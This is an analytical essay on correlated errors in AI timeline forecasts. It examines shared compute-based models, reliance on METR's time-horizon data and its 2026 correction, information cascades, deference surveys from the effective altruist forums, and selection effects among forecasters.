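Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. If so, a forecaster's employer is a poor guide to their forecast. But this is the reviewers' judgement, which is weaker evidence than a count of how often colleagues disagree. Language models drafted most of their review, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. They thank both Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan, one of the Princeton critics of AI risk forecasts, so a map that linked people by acknowledgements would also connect opponents.

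*XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, which Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, compares Epoch AI's assumptions with forecasts from XPT, a tournament the institute ran in 2022. Epoch's staff gave feedback on the post. Epoch's model uses trends in spending, computing power and algorithms to estimate when transformative AI might arrive. Its default range for yearly growth in spending was 34% to 91.4%, while the tournament's superforecasters gave 6.4% to 11% and its experts 5.7% to 19.5%. Over ten years, Epoch's rates would multiply spending by 19 to 660, and the superforecasters' rates by 1.9 to 2.8.

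The groups also differed on how quickly better algorithms would increase what a model learns from a given amount of computing power. Epoch's default range implied an efficiency gain of 1.6 to 4.5 times a year, compared with 1.2 to 1.6 times for the superforecasters. The institute and Epoch were in friendly contact and used the same forum, but they published numbers that would lead to very different timelines. This was possible because the institute was collecting other people's forecasts. Its results are therefore weak evidence of whether its own staff think like Epoch's, but they show that an organisation inside the network can bring in views from outside it.

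Samotsvety and Metaculus also shared a forecaster, Lifland, yet at one point a Samotsvety estimate of AI risk was 25% while a Metaculus estimate was 2% to 2.5%. Differences in the questions may explain part of the gap.

Observers also describe separate social circles within the field, with Epoch's staff apart from the people around MIRI and those around Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley. If they are right, treating everyone with an EA grant as one bloc would overstate the overlap, and forecasters' errors might cluster by circle. But these are impressions, and testing them would require mapping the network properly.

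### What a network study would need

The closest thing to such a map covers co-authorship of research papers. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. They then linked co-authors, keeping only the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the set. Of these links, 83.1% joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. Shuffling the labels at random or rewiring the links gave significantly lower figures, so chance doesn't explain the divide.

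The 83.1% depends heavily on how the calculation treated people who had written on both safety and ethics, who made up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links were with other ethics researchers. The three percentages fit together exactly if everyone in the links counted was labelled either "safety" or "ethics", so the calculation must have left the mixed authors out or assigned each of them to one side. If it left them out, the 83.1% describes only collaborations among people who had written on just one of the two subjects.

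A few people provide many of the links between the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of links within a field rose to 90.7%. But the study doesn't compare these fields with other pairs of specialties, which may be just as far apart. It also excludes preprints, and many AI forecasts are published as reports, websites or blog posts, so a scenario like *AI 2027* would not appear in the data.

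*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented in August 2026, also maps collaboration among AI safety researchers, and finds that people with mixed credentials connect universities with companies. The map covers publications chosen to suit the paper's question, so it can't show how dense the whole field is. It too concerns safety research, not forecasting.

A study of forecasters would have to define its population by what people publish. It could include everyone who gave a dated, numerical forecast about AI during a set period, whether they worked at a bank, a university or a nonprofit in Berkeley. It would then record several kinds of tie between each pair, such as a shared employer, funder or office, and when each tie began. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people to play down a project's link to effective altruism. Public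 records would therefore miss some ties, and the study would also need interviews.

The next step would be to compare the map with the forecasts. Forty forecasters make 780 pairs, and for each pair one could measure how strongly their errors correlate on questions both had answered. If social ties matter, closely tied pairs should show higher correlations than distant pairs. The 780 pairs are not independent observations, because each forecaster appears in 39 of them. To account for this, one could shuffle the forecasters' names across the map thousands of times and count how often the shuffled maps produce as strong a relationship, much as Roytburg and Miller did with their labels.

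Even a clear link between shared affiliations and similar errors could arise because colleagues influence each other or because like-minded people join the same groups. Comparing forecasters' errors before and after they joined would help distinguish these explanations. If two forecasters' errors became more alike only after they joined the same group, influence is the better explanation, unless they both switched to the same new data at that time. If their errors were equally alike beforehand, selection is more likely. No published study appears to have made this comparison for AI forecasters.

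## Common data, common models and common habits of reasoning

Forecasters with no social ties may still use the same charts, forecasting models or even language models. Shared charts are easier to trace than social ties because people who build quantitative models of AI progress usually publish their inputs.

### From biological anchors to the AI Futures Model

Ajeya Cotra wrote the biological anchors report for Open Philanthropy in 2020. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with the algorithms of that year. Nobody had built such a system, so she based her estimates on biology. They ranged from the computation a human brain performs by adulthood to the computation performed over all of evolution. She then projected how quickly algorithms would improve, how quickly computing would get cheaper and how much developers would spend. In her model,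 transformative AI becomes possible once developers can afford a large enough training run.

The model gave a 46% chance of this by 2050. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that Cotra expected the model's probabilities to be too high in the short run, because data, testing or regulation could delay AI that developers could already afford. She expected them to be too low in the long run, because researchers would probably have found another route.

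Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published his compute-centric model of takeoff in 2023. It covers the period in which AI goes from doing some human work to doing all of it. He kept Cotra's idea of a training requirement and drew on her estimates of its size, but made automation gradual. As *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) rises, AI takes over a growing share of tasks. Some of those tasks are research on chips and algorithms, so automating them speeds up further progress.

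Epoch AI released its Direct Approach model in May 2023. According to Hadshar, it resembles Cotra's model but uses newer data, and it relies on scaling laws instead of biology. Scaling laws are measured relationships between the computation used in training and a model's performance. Epoch's default settings extend past trends, and Epoch did not present the result as its staff's overall view.

The AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues released at the end of 2025, has a feedback loop like Davidson's but sets the requirement differently. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group extended METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute this would take. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original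 time-horizon paper, published a simpler version with eight parameters. According to METR's summary, his model predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032.

These models have produced different dates. Cotra's median in 2020 was 2050, and the Direct Approach gave 2036. But they all assume that enough effective compute will bring the milestone. If the obstacle is something else, such as a shortage of good training data, they could all be too early for the same reason. The AI Futures Model in effect assumes that data improves in step with algorithms, and Lifland guesses that modelling data separately would lengthen his timelines a bit.

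### Three readings of one dataset

METR's time horizons have become the most widely shared input among AI forecasters. METR tests AI models on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time.

In 2026 three organisations said that time horizons were doubling about every four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives separate figures for software and cybersecurity. The other two organisations' figures are in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

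| Organisation | Doubling time | Data |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, software | 4.2 months, or 4 with Claude Mythos Preview included | METR's 80% time horizons since late 2024 |
| AI Futures Project | 4 months (Kokotajlo), 4.5 months (Lifland) | METR's time horizons, version 1.1 |
| Anthropic | "roughly every four months" | METR's time horizons |
| AISI, cybersecurity | 4.7 months | AISI's own tasks |

The first three rows are readings of METR's data. Their agreement shows that different people get similar slopes when they fit a trend to much the same points. It doesn't show whether METR chose representative tasks, because an unrepresentative set would affect all three readings. Suppose the choice of tasks typically shifts the estimated doubling time by half a month, and each reader's own choices add an unrelated error of a quarter of a month. The errors then have a correlation of 0.8, and the three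 readings together are about as informative as 1.2 independent ones.

METR's data can also yield figures other than four months. In January 2026, METR (2026) itself reported a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, so changing only the starting year reduces the estimate from more than four months to less than three.

AISI's cybersecurity figure comes closer to a second measurement, since AISI used its own tasks. But it covers many of the same AI models and uses the same basic method, and in January METR moved its tests to Inspect, software that AISI developed. AISI's estimate is also unsettled, with the doubling time falling from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months three months later. Two newer models then beat even the faster trend, but they succeeded on nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so the tests could no longer measure them well. Still,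 a different team using different tasks also found doubling within months, which supports rapid growth better than a fourth reading of METR's chart would.

METR's January revision of its task set shows how one organisation's choice of tasks can affect forecasts elsewhere. The revision enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. People had been timed on only 5 of those 31, and the other lengths were estimates. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the apparent acceleration came from a change in the test.

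AI Futures Project gave METR's faster trend as one reason for shortening its timelines that spring. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their other reasons included new models that stayed on the faster trend and the growing use of coding agents. But they called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding.

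Others relied on the same data. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January revision, says the new pace suggests a median of three years to AGI. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* lists METR's doubling time among the reasons for its own update. A reader who counted these posts and AI Futures Project as separate signs of short timelines would count METR's tasks several times. *How to game the METR plot* points out that during 2025 the best models' progress fell between one and four hours, a range in which METR then had only 14 tasks.

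### The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. METR (2026) explained the mistake later that month. Its model gives the chance that an AI completes a task as

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β],

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the AI's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow.

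A shallower curve raises the time horizons of strong models and lowers those of weak ones. If a strong model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and β is 1, its time horizon is 4 hours. If the penalty pushes β down to 0.9, the curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, and the time horizon becomes 4 hours 40 minutes. For a weak model that completes 20% of one-hour tasks, the same change shortens the time horizon from 15 minutes to 13. Newer models tend to be stronger, so the mistake made progress look faster than it was.

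The error in any one forecast was probably small. With a doubling time of four months, a 20% cut removes a little over a month of progress. If the whole error had built up over two years, a true doubling time of four months would have looked like 3.8, and a forecaster projecting ten more doublings would have named a date about three months too early. But everyone who relied on the 50% figures would have been early for the same reason.

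Forecasts based on 80% time horizons, which AI Futures Project uses for its coding milestone, would have had a different error. The penalty lowered the 80% time horizons of all models, and lowered those of older models the most. A forecaster would have started from too low a level and projected too fast a rise, and the two errors would have partly cancelled out.

In its explanation, METR also describes larger uncertainties. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Without the publicly available tasks, the figure is 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public research tasks, which Anthropic told METR it had not trained on. The estimated lengths of some of the longest tasks are also probably too high, which inflates the time horizons of the best models. A rough correction for this, with the public tasks left out, lowers Opus 4.6's time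 horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes.

Most of the reasonable alternatives that METR tried lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models, though the new estimates stayed within its very wide margins of error. People who quote METR's central figures may therefore all tend to overstate what current models can do. But if the growth rate is right, even the fall from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes equals less than five months of progress. An error in the growth rate matters more, because the difference between doubling every four months and every seven adds up to two and a half years over ten doublings.

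Forecasters could make a more serious shared error by treating METR's tasks as a guide to real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that AI does worse on messier tasks. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the time-horizon paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

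The writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict extrapolations of METR's chart. He says the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations predict. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the gap persists, the forecasts of everyone who applied METR's trend to real research will have been too early.

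METR has begun to test this kind of work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results in November, after METR had added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, such as designing a new test of AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The time horizons on METR's chart kept growing, doubling about every 3.6 months, according to a report from The Information cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

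### Coding uplift and revenue as further anchors

On 16 August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two more ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. The group had two main complaints about time horizons. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. People also disagree about how much the doubling time will shrink, and that one assumption can change the forecast a great deal.

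The group now gives most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the simple version of the method extrapolates uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that the Automated Coder would require an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. A starting uplift of 1.2 would move the date to about May 2029, and a starting uplift of 4 would move it to about September 2027.

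These starting values span most of the evidence Kokotajlo considered. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had estimated their own uplift at about 4 on average, but employees of an AI company may well overestimate it. Kokotajlo also used a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and he lengthened his doubling time partly out of respect for Greenblatt's and Lifland's judgement. The new method depends less on METR's tasks and more on the opinions of Anthropic's employees and a few colleagues.

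METR also supplies evidence about uplift, including a November study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (range about 1.3 to 3 times), and many readers shortened their timelines in response. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. Acceleration in capabilities is a broader quantity than coding uplift. Still, a forecaster who switches from time horizons to measures of acceleration may be relying on METR for both.

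The second new method uses the revenue of the leading AI company. AI Futures Project relates revenue to Epoch's capability index, extrapolates the relationship, and guesses how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have. Revenue comes from company accounts, so a flaw in METR's tasks would not affect it. But the last step is a guess, and revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers.

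With Kokotajlo's inputs, the three methods gave nearly the same date, which he took as some reason for more confidence. This agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would be, because he chose the inputs for all three methods and they share the same projection of general AI progress. The group acknowledged that its members might have chosen inputs that fitted their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing. Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift method before he set his uplift inputs. Extra anchors can still expose a mistake in one dataset, especially if someone with different views chooses the inputs.

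### Tournament forecasts in Epoch's model

A model's forecast reflects both its inputs and its structure, and an exercise by the Forecasting Research Institute helps separate the two. The institute put participants' forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress from its 2022 tournament, XPT, into Epoch's Direct Approach model and left the rest of the model unchanged. As Hadshar reports, the institute could then compare the results with a survey that asked participants directly about transformative AI.

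| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year from the model | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2070 from the model | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Chance by 2070 when asked directly | – | 3.75% | 16% |

Replacing Epoch's inputs with the superforecasters' lowered the chance by 2070 from 76% to 53%, and replacing the model with the superforecasters' own judgement lowered it further to 3.75%. The first step divided the odds by about 3 and the second by about 29. For the experts, who included specialists in other catastrophic risks as well as AI, the factors were about 1.7 and 10. Disagreement about inputs explains much less of the gap than whatever separates the model from the participants' overall judgement.

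Epoch's model and the survey differ partly in how they define the event. Epoch's model estimates when AI will perform a transformative task as well as people do. The survey defined transformative AI as causing a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. AI might meet the first definition decades before the second. But even when the survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or has a comparable effect, superforecasters gave it only a 13% chance by 2070.

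The institute repeated the exercise with Cotra's model, again using superforecasters' estimates for some inputs and keeping her distribution for the computation required. That produced a chance of about 35% by 2070. Both models gave much earlier dates than the superforecasters did when asked directly, but the second result adds only limited support because Epoch's model closely follows Cotra's. Cotra also influenced the inputs, since some tournament teams followed her when they predicted fast growth in spending.

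So people who disagree about spending and algorithms can still err in the same direction if they all use a compute-based model. The exercise doesn't show that the model, rather than the superforecasters' direct answers, is wrong. Those answers were hard to reconcile with one another. The superforecasters' median probability of >15% growth was 3.75% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, even though any such growth by 2070 would also count by 2100. During the tournament, their median date for an "advanced AI" that passes several demanding tests was 2060. They may have considered real obstacles that the models omit, or they may not have worked out what their own inputs implied.

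### Explicit priors, point probabilities and reference classes

Critics also trace shared error to a style of reasoning. Members of the effective altruist and rationalist communities often state a prior and give a single probability, even for an event without precedent. They also look for a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases used to estimate how often such events happen. *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on how effective altruists reason, calls attaching explicit probabilities to claims "sociologically unusual". Karnofsky uses the term "Bayesian Mindset" for the wider approach of putting numbers on uncertainty and letting those numbers guide decisions.

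The essay's main objection is that a probability is only as good as the list of possibilities behind it. A poker player who knows the deck and the rules can usefully calculate the chance that an opponent holds a certain hand. Someone who has never heard of card games would do better to ask what is going on. The proofs that ideal reasoners should follow the rules of probability assume that these reasoners already know every way the world could be. Real forecasters don't, and imitating one part of an ideal reasoner's behaviour won't necessarily bring them closer to the ideal.

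According to the essay, we would be justified in trusting distant forecasts if the forecasters had a good record on near-term questions, we understood what made them good, and the same forces drove near-term and distant events. The author doubts that models such as Cotra's meet this standard. One defence of explicit numbers, which the author partly accepts, is that people have to act on some estimate anyway, and writing it down makes it easier to challenge.

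None of this implies that forecasts lean towards early dates. Forecasters will expect AI too soon if they overlook an obstacle, and too late if they overlook a new route to it. Cotra expected her own model to err in different directions for different dates. The Open Philanthropy report that relied most openly on priors also gave a low probability, 20%, of AI by 2100.

Superforecasters in the tournament, who routinely use explicit probabilities and reference classes, gave much later dates than Epoch's model. Even on a single question, reference classes could support either faster or slower progress, so which one a forecaster chose mattered far more than whether they used one. When asked how much more efficiently AI would learn to classify images, after a 44-fold gain in seven years, some teams extended that record as the base rate, which for one forecaster meant a further 222-fold gain by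 2030. Another team discussed whether growth that fast usually falls back towards the average.

Nobody seems to have tested whether forecasters who reason this way predict events too early more often than others with the same information. Researchers could randomly assign forecasters either to write down a prior and a reference class before answering or to answer in their usual way, then compare the direction of their errors once the questions resolve.

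## Who defers to whom on AI timelines

*Deference* means adopting another person's estimate, wholly or partly, in place of one's own reasoning. It is often sensible, since few people have time to study AI progress themselves. Someone who adopts a timeline based on METR's data depends on that data too, even if they have never looked at it. When many people repeat an estimate, it can look like many separate judgements, and the people repeating it may not know how few sources it came from.

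### How an information cascade forms

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide in turn and see earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them. To apply the model to timelines, suppose that AGI will arrive either soon or late, and that the two are initially equally likely. Each forecaster privately finds one clue, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. They then announce "soon" or "late" one after another, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own clue.

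1. Priya speaks first. Her clue points to "soon", so she says "soon", and everyone can tell what her clue was.
2. Tom's clue also points to "soon". Each such clue multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the odds are now 49 to 9, or 84%, and he says "soon". If his clue had pointed to "late", the two clues would have cancelled and he would have said "late". His announcement therefore reveals his clue as well.
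3. Mei's clue points to "late", which brings the odds back to 7 to 3. She still has 70% for "soon", so she says "soon". She would have said it with either clue, so nobody learns anything from her.
4. Omar knows this. He can learn only from Priya and Tom, just as Mei did, so he says "soon" whatever his clue is. So does everyone after him.

When the first two clues agree, they are both wrong about 16% of the time, and everyone who follows is wrong too. If the first two disagree, they cancel out and the third person is back in Priya's position. If 21 forecasters all published their clues, the majority would be wrong less than 3% of the time. In the cascade, the last 19 clues could all point to "late" and nobody would find out. An outsider who hears 21 people say "soon" and counts each as a separate clue would put the odds in favor of "soon" at more than 50 million to one, when the evidence supports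 odds of about five to one.

The result depends on what undecided people do. In the 1992 model they toss a coin, which makes each announcement less informative. If each person's clue is right 70% of the time, the chance of ending in a wrong cascade rises to 25%. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, that a little overconfidence can therefore help the group. Someone who slightly overrates their own clue follows it instead of tossing the coin, so later people learn what it was.

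A group is more likely to be wrong when a respected member speaks first. If everyone knows that Priya's clues are right 71% of the time and other people's 70%, even Tom will follow her against his own clue. The whole group then relies on a single clue and is wrong 29% of the time. According to the same review, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, which limits this kind of influence. In AI forecasting, the best-known people often publish first and everyone else reads them.

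Cascades are also fragile. Everyone knows that the consensus rests on little evidence, so one new public clue pointing to "late" would be enough for the next forecaster's own clue to affect their forecast again, and the group can then reverse itself.

Forecasters usually publish a year or a probability, which lets others learn more. If Mei had said "70%" just after Tom said "84%", Omar could have worked out that her clue pointed to "late", because a "soon" clue would have taken her to 93%. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that cascades generally don't form when people can adjust their answers slightly to reflect their evidence. But coarse answers can still hide evidence. Suppose our forecasters may say only 0%, 50% or 100%, and lose points equal to the squared error. Someone who answers 0% or 100% to match a 70% clue loses 0.3 points on average, while someone who answers 50% loses 0.25.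 Priya therefore says 50% whatever her clue is, as does everyone after her, so no clue becomes public. Likewise, people who say only that they have "short timelines", or that nobody knows, hide much of what they have seen.

Exact numbers can still mislead if readers don't know their source. If Tom and Mei have no evidence of their own and repeat Priya's 70%, their forecasts add no evidence to hers, and Omar should count the three as one.

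### Whom forum users named in 2022

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) wrote that people in the effective altruist and rationalist communities often asked one another for their timelines but seldom said how they had reached them. He worried that everyone was treating everyone else's view as independent when all of it came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". He expected this to produce overconfidence and small groups whose members had converged just by talking to each other.

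One reader of the post recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI was about to reach some threshold. They believed it because smart people they trusted were saying so. When he asked further, he traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The reader no longer remembered the threshold, but he remembered that Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. A dozen people who repeat one source are as reliable as that source, and the source may be very reliable.

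Kokotajlo suggested a survey, and Clarke's post invited readers to take it. In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong named the people or sources they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines, with their own independent view as an option. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reported that the two most common answers were the respondent's own view and Ajeya Cotra, each named at least twice as often as any answer below them. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone below them. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order a little but not the overall picture.

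Karnofsky's published timelines drew on Cotra's report, so a respondent who named both had partly named one source twice. Clarke therefore also counted the answers by cluster, grouping people whose views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. He put Cotra, her report, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster and Yudkowsky and MIRI in another, and left Kokotajlo on his own. He presented this as one reasonable grouping among several. People within a cluster could still disagree about dates. By the time of the survey, Cotra's median for transformative AI was 2040, about twenty years earlier than the median Karnofsky had given in 2021.

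Cotra had brought her median forward by ten years since 2020, and anyone who copied her forecast would have made the same change. If half the members of a group had copied her, the group's average would have moved five years earlier, even though only one person had re-examined the evidence.

Some of the results suggested less deference than Clarke had expected. Respondents named a wider variety of people, and more of them cited their own view. Fewer relied on Metaculus or on surveys of AI researchers, which he thought was good, partly because many of the researchers gave inconsistent answers. Other results worried him more. Some of the less popular people probably deferred to the more popular ones, which would make deference more concentrated than the counts suggest. He also concluded that someone who talked to lots of people about timelines could shift the community's beliefs more than he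 had thought.

The many votes for "my own view" may overstate how common independent views are. Clarke said it is "cool" in these communities to have worked things out for yourself, and people who had done so may have been more willing to answer. One respondent later wrote that they had probably claimed an independent view but had really had a mixture of confusion, other people's forecasts and intuitions picked up from friends. Hearing Cotra's forecast of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five or seven years had influenced this respondent more than a careful look at their methods would have justified.

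The survey was open to anyone who saw it, so its 91 respondents probably don't represent the two forums, let alone AI forecasters. It recorded whom people followed but not how closely. Someone who copied Cotra's median and someone who shifted their own by a year because of it could have given the same answer. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much checking turns a borrowed view into an independent one. The results support the claim that a few people had a lot of influence, but they aren't enough to calculate an effective number of forecasters.

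The survey's results are also four years old, and nobody seems to have repeated it. The sources of influence have changed since then. Cotra later wrote that she now deferred heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and to engineers at Redwood and METR, because they knew the main arguments as well as she did and had far more practical experience with the best AI systems. Kokotajlo's work on coding uplift also drew on Greenblatt's opinion, so anyone who now averages Cotra, Kokotajlo and Greenblatt counts some of that opinion three times.

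Cascades could also explain some of the similarity between published forecasts. As of early 2024, most of the recent median forecasts put transformative AI, or something close to it, 10 to 40 years away. The sources included surveys of researchers and the public, prediction sites, and quantitative models. In a 2023 survey of 2,000 British adults, the median answer for AGI was in the 2030s, and the Metaculus median in February 2024 was 2031. The adults might have formed their own impressions of AI, or they might have repeated dates from news stories about Metaculus or the heads of AI companies.

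### Why deferring can help each person and hurt the group

In the cascade example, forecasters who rely on their own clue are right 70% of the time, while those who follow the first two are right about 84% of the time. Following is therefore the sensible choice for each forecaster, but it harms later people, who never learn what the followers' own clues were.

The same conflict arises when people forecast a specific year. Suppose eleven forecasters each make an independent estimate with a typical error of 10 years. One of them is famous, and the other ten each publish the midpoint between her estimate and their own. Each follower's typical error falls to 7.1 years, because the midpoint averages two independent errors. But every follower's forecast now includes half of the famous forecaster's error, so the average of the ten typically misses by 5.2 years, whereas the average of their original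 estimates would have missed by 3.2.

When forecasters defer to others on AI timelines, the group loses information only if they had something of their own to add. If they would have been guessing, the group loses little, provided nobody counts their forecasts as independent evidence. People without relevant knowledge can therefore defer freely as long as they say so, but a specialist who defers out of modesty may withhold information that others can't get elsewhere.

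Deference also affects which research topics people choose. A reader of Aird's *Independent impressions* (2021) argued that if everyone chose topics according to the same consensus, the community would put too much effort into the most likely scenario. If people followed their own views, their work would be distributed across scenarios in roughly the same way as their beliefs. Aird replied that people could avoid overinvesting in one scenario by tracking the uncertainty in the consensus and planning a portfolio of work, and that some people are much better suited to one project than another. Someone who thinks X matters most but is especially good at Y can reasonably work on Y if a trusted colleague thinks Y is important.

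### Proposals for reporting deference

Clarke asked people who state a timeline to say whom they are following and how, and to ask others the same. A listener learns far more from such an answer than from "my median is 2040". For example, a forecaster might say that she spent half an hour putting her own numbers into Cotra's model, got a median of 2030, and hasn't decided whether she accepts the model's assumptions. Another might say that he is copying Cotra because she seems to have thought about timelines the most, or that he has no view and doesn't know whom to trust.

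How people defer matters because they use the word "deference" for different things, as one of Clarke's readers pointed out. Suppose you give AGI by 2035 an 80% chance and an expert gives it 60%. If you adopt the expert's number, you go down to 60%. But suppose the expert moved from 50% to 60% because of evidence you haven't seen. That evidence raised the expert's odds by a factor of 1.5, so it should raise yours from 4 to 1 to 6 to 1, or about 86%. The same expert opinion can therefore move two people in opposite directions, and both might say they had deferred. The reader suggested a survey that would ask people for a probability, show them someone else's, and then ask again, which would measure how they defer as well as to whom.

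Aird proposes keeping two beliefs. An *independent impression* is what you would think if you ignored what other people believe and how trustworthy they are, though you may still use their arguments. An *all-things-considered belief* also takes their opinions into account. He recommends acting on the all-things-considered belief, feeling free to report the independent impression even when experts disagree, and always saying which one you are giving. If everyone reports independent impressions, a reader can combine them without counting the same opinion repeatedly.

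One forecaster who sees a 50% chance of AI fully automating AI research within five years follows a version of this advice. To avoid starting a cascade, he usually states probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring to others. Taking their views into account widens his distribution and makes his median later, though he thinks the difference is small. The forecast he makes without deferring is more useful for pooling with many others, while the adjusted one is better for a reader who wants one person's best guess.

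The two beliefs are hard to keep apart. Several readers of both posts thought the beliefs would blend over time, and the forecaster above said he couldn't fully separate them because so much of his thinking came from conversations. People can also mistake deference for reasoning. If a friend gives technical reasons for thinking AI is a certain number of years away, you may believe the reasons persuaded you when you mainly trusted the friend. The arguments you hear are also selected, since a friend who expects AGI soon may never have come across the best case against that view, or may not think to mention it.

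Another of Clarke's readers described the opposite habit, "anti-deference", in which people discount a view because of who holds it. If the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, argues that current methods can't produce AGI, some members of the community might become more confident that they can. The reader added that the community overlooks fields with few ties to it, such as cognitive science and the history of technology. Asking people whom they defer to would not reveal this, because few would list the people they have stopped listening to.

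## Self-selection: who becomes an AI forecaster and who answers surveys

Deference can make forecasters' predicted dates more alike once they belong to the same community. Their dates may also be alike beforehand, because the decision to join depends partly on what a person already believes. People who expect transformative AI within ten years have good reason to make forecasting it their work, while those who expect it in 2090, or never, usually do other work. This is an example of a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because the people who enter a group or answer a survey differ from those who do not.

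### How selection produces early dates

Suppose people's dates for transformative AI follow a normal distribution centred on 2060 with a standard deviation of 20 years, and everyone has equally good evidence. Only those who expect it before 2040 become forecasters. They make up 16% of the population, and their average date is about 2030, thirty years earlier than everyone's. (The curve gives about 4% of people dates before 2026, which have already passed. Leaving them out moves the forecasters' average to 2034.)

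The forecasters also agree more closely than the population does, with a standard deviation of 9 years instead of 20. The entry rule alone produced this agreement, though an outsider might mistake it for a sign of strong evidence.

We also can't learn much about what most people think from the forecasters' average. In the table, the entry rule stays the same while the population's beliefs change.

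| Centre of the population's dates | Share who become forecasters | Forecasters' average date |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 31% | 2027 |
| 2060 | 16% | 2030 |
| 2070 | 7% | 2031 |

If the whole population's AI timelines shift by twenty years, the forecasters' timelines shift by only four. The share of people who become forecasters changes much more, so it would help to know how many people looked into AI timelines and then moved on to something else, but nobody seems to track that number.

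Real communities have no such strict rule. If a person's chance of joining halves for every 20 years later they expect AI to arrive, the joiners' average forecast is about 2046, which is 14 years earlier than the population's. The joiners still disagree with one another as much as the population does, so a wide range of views inside a community doesn't rule out selection.

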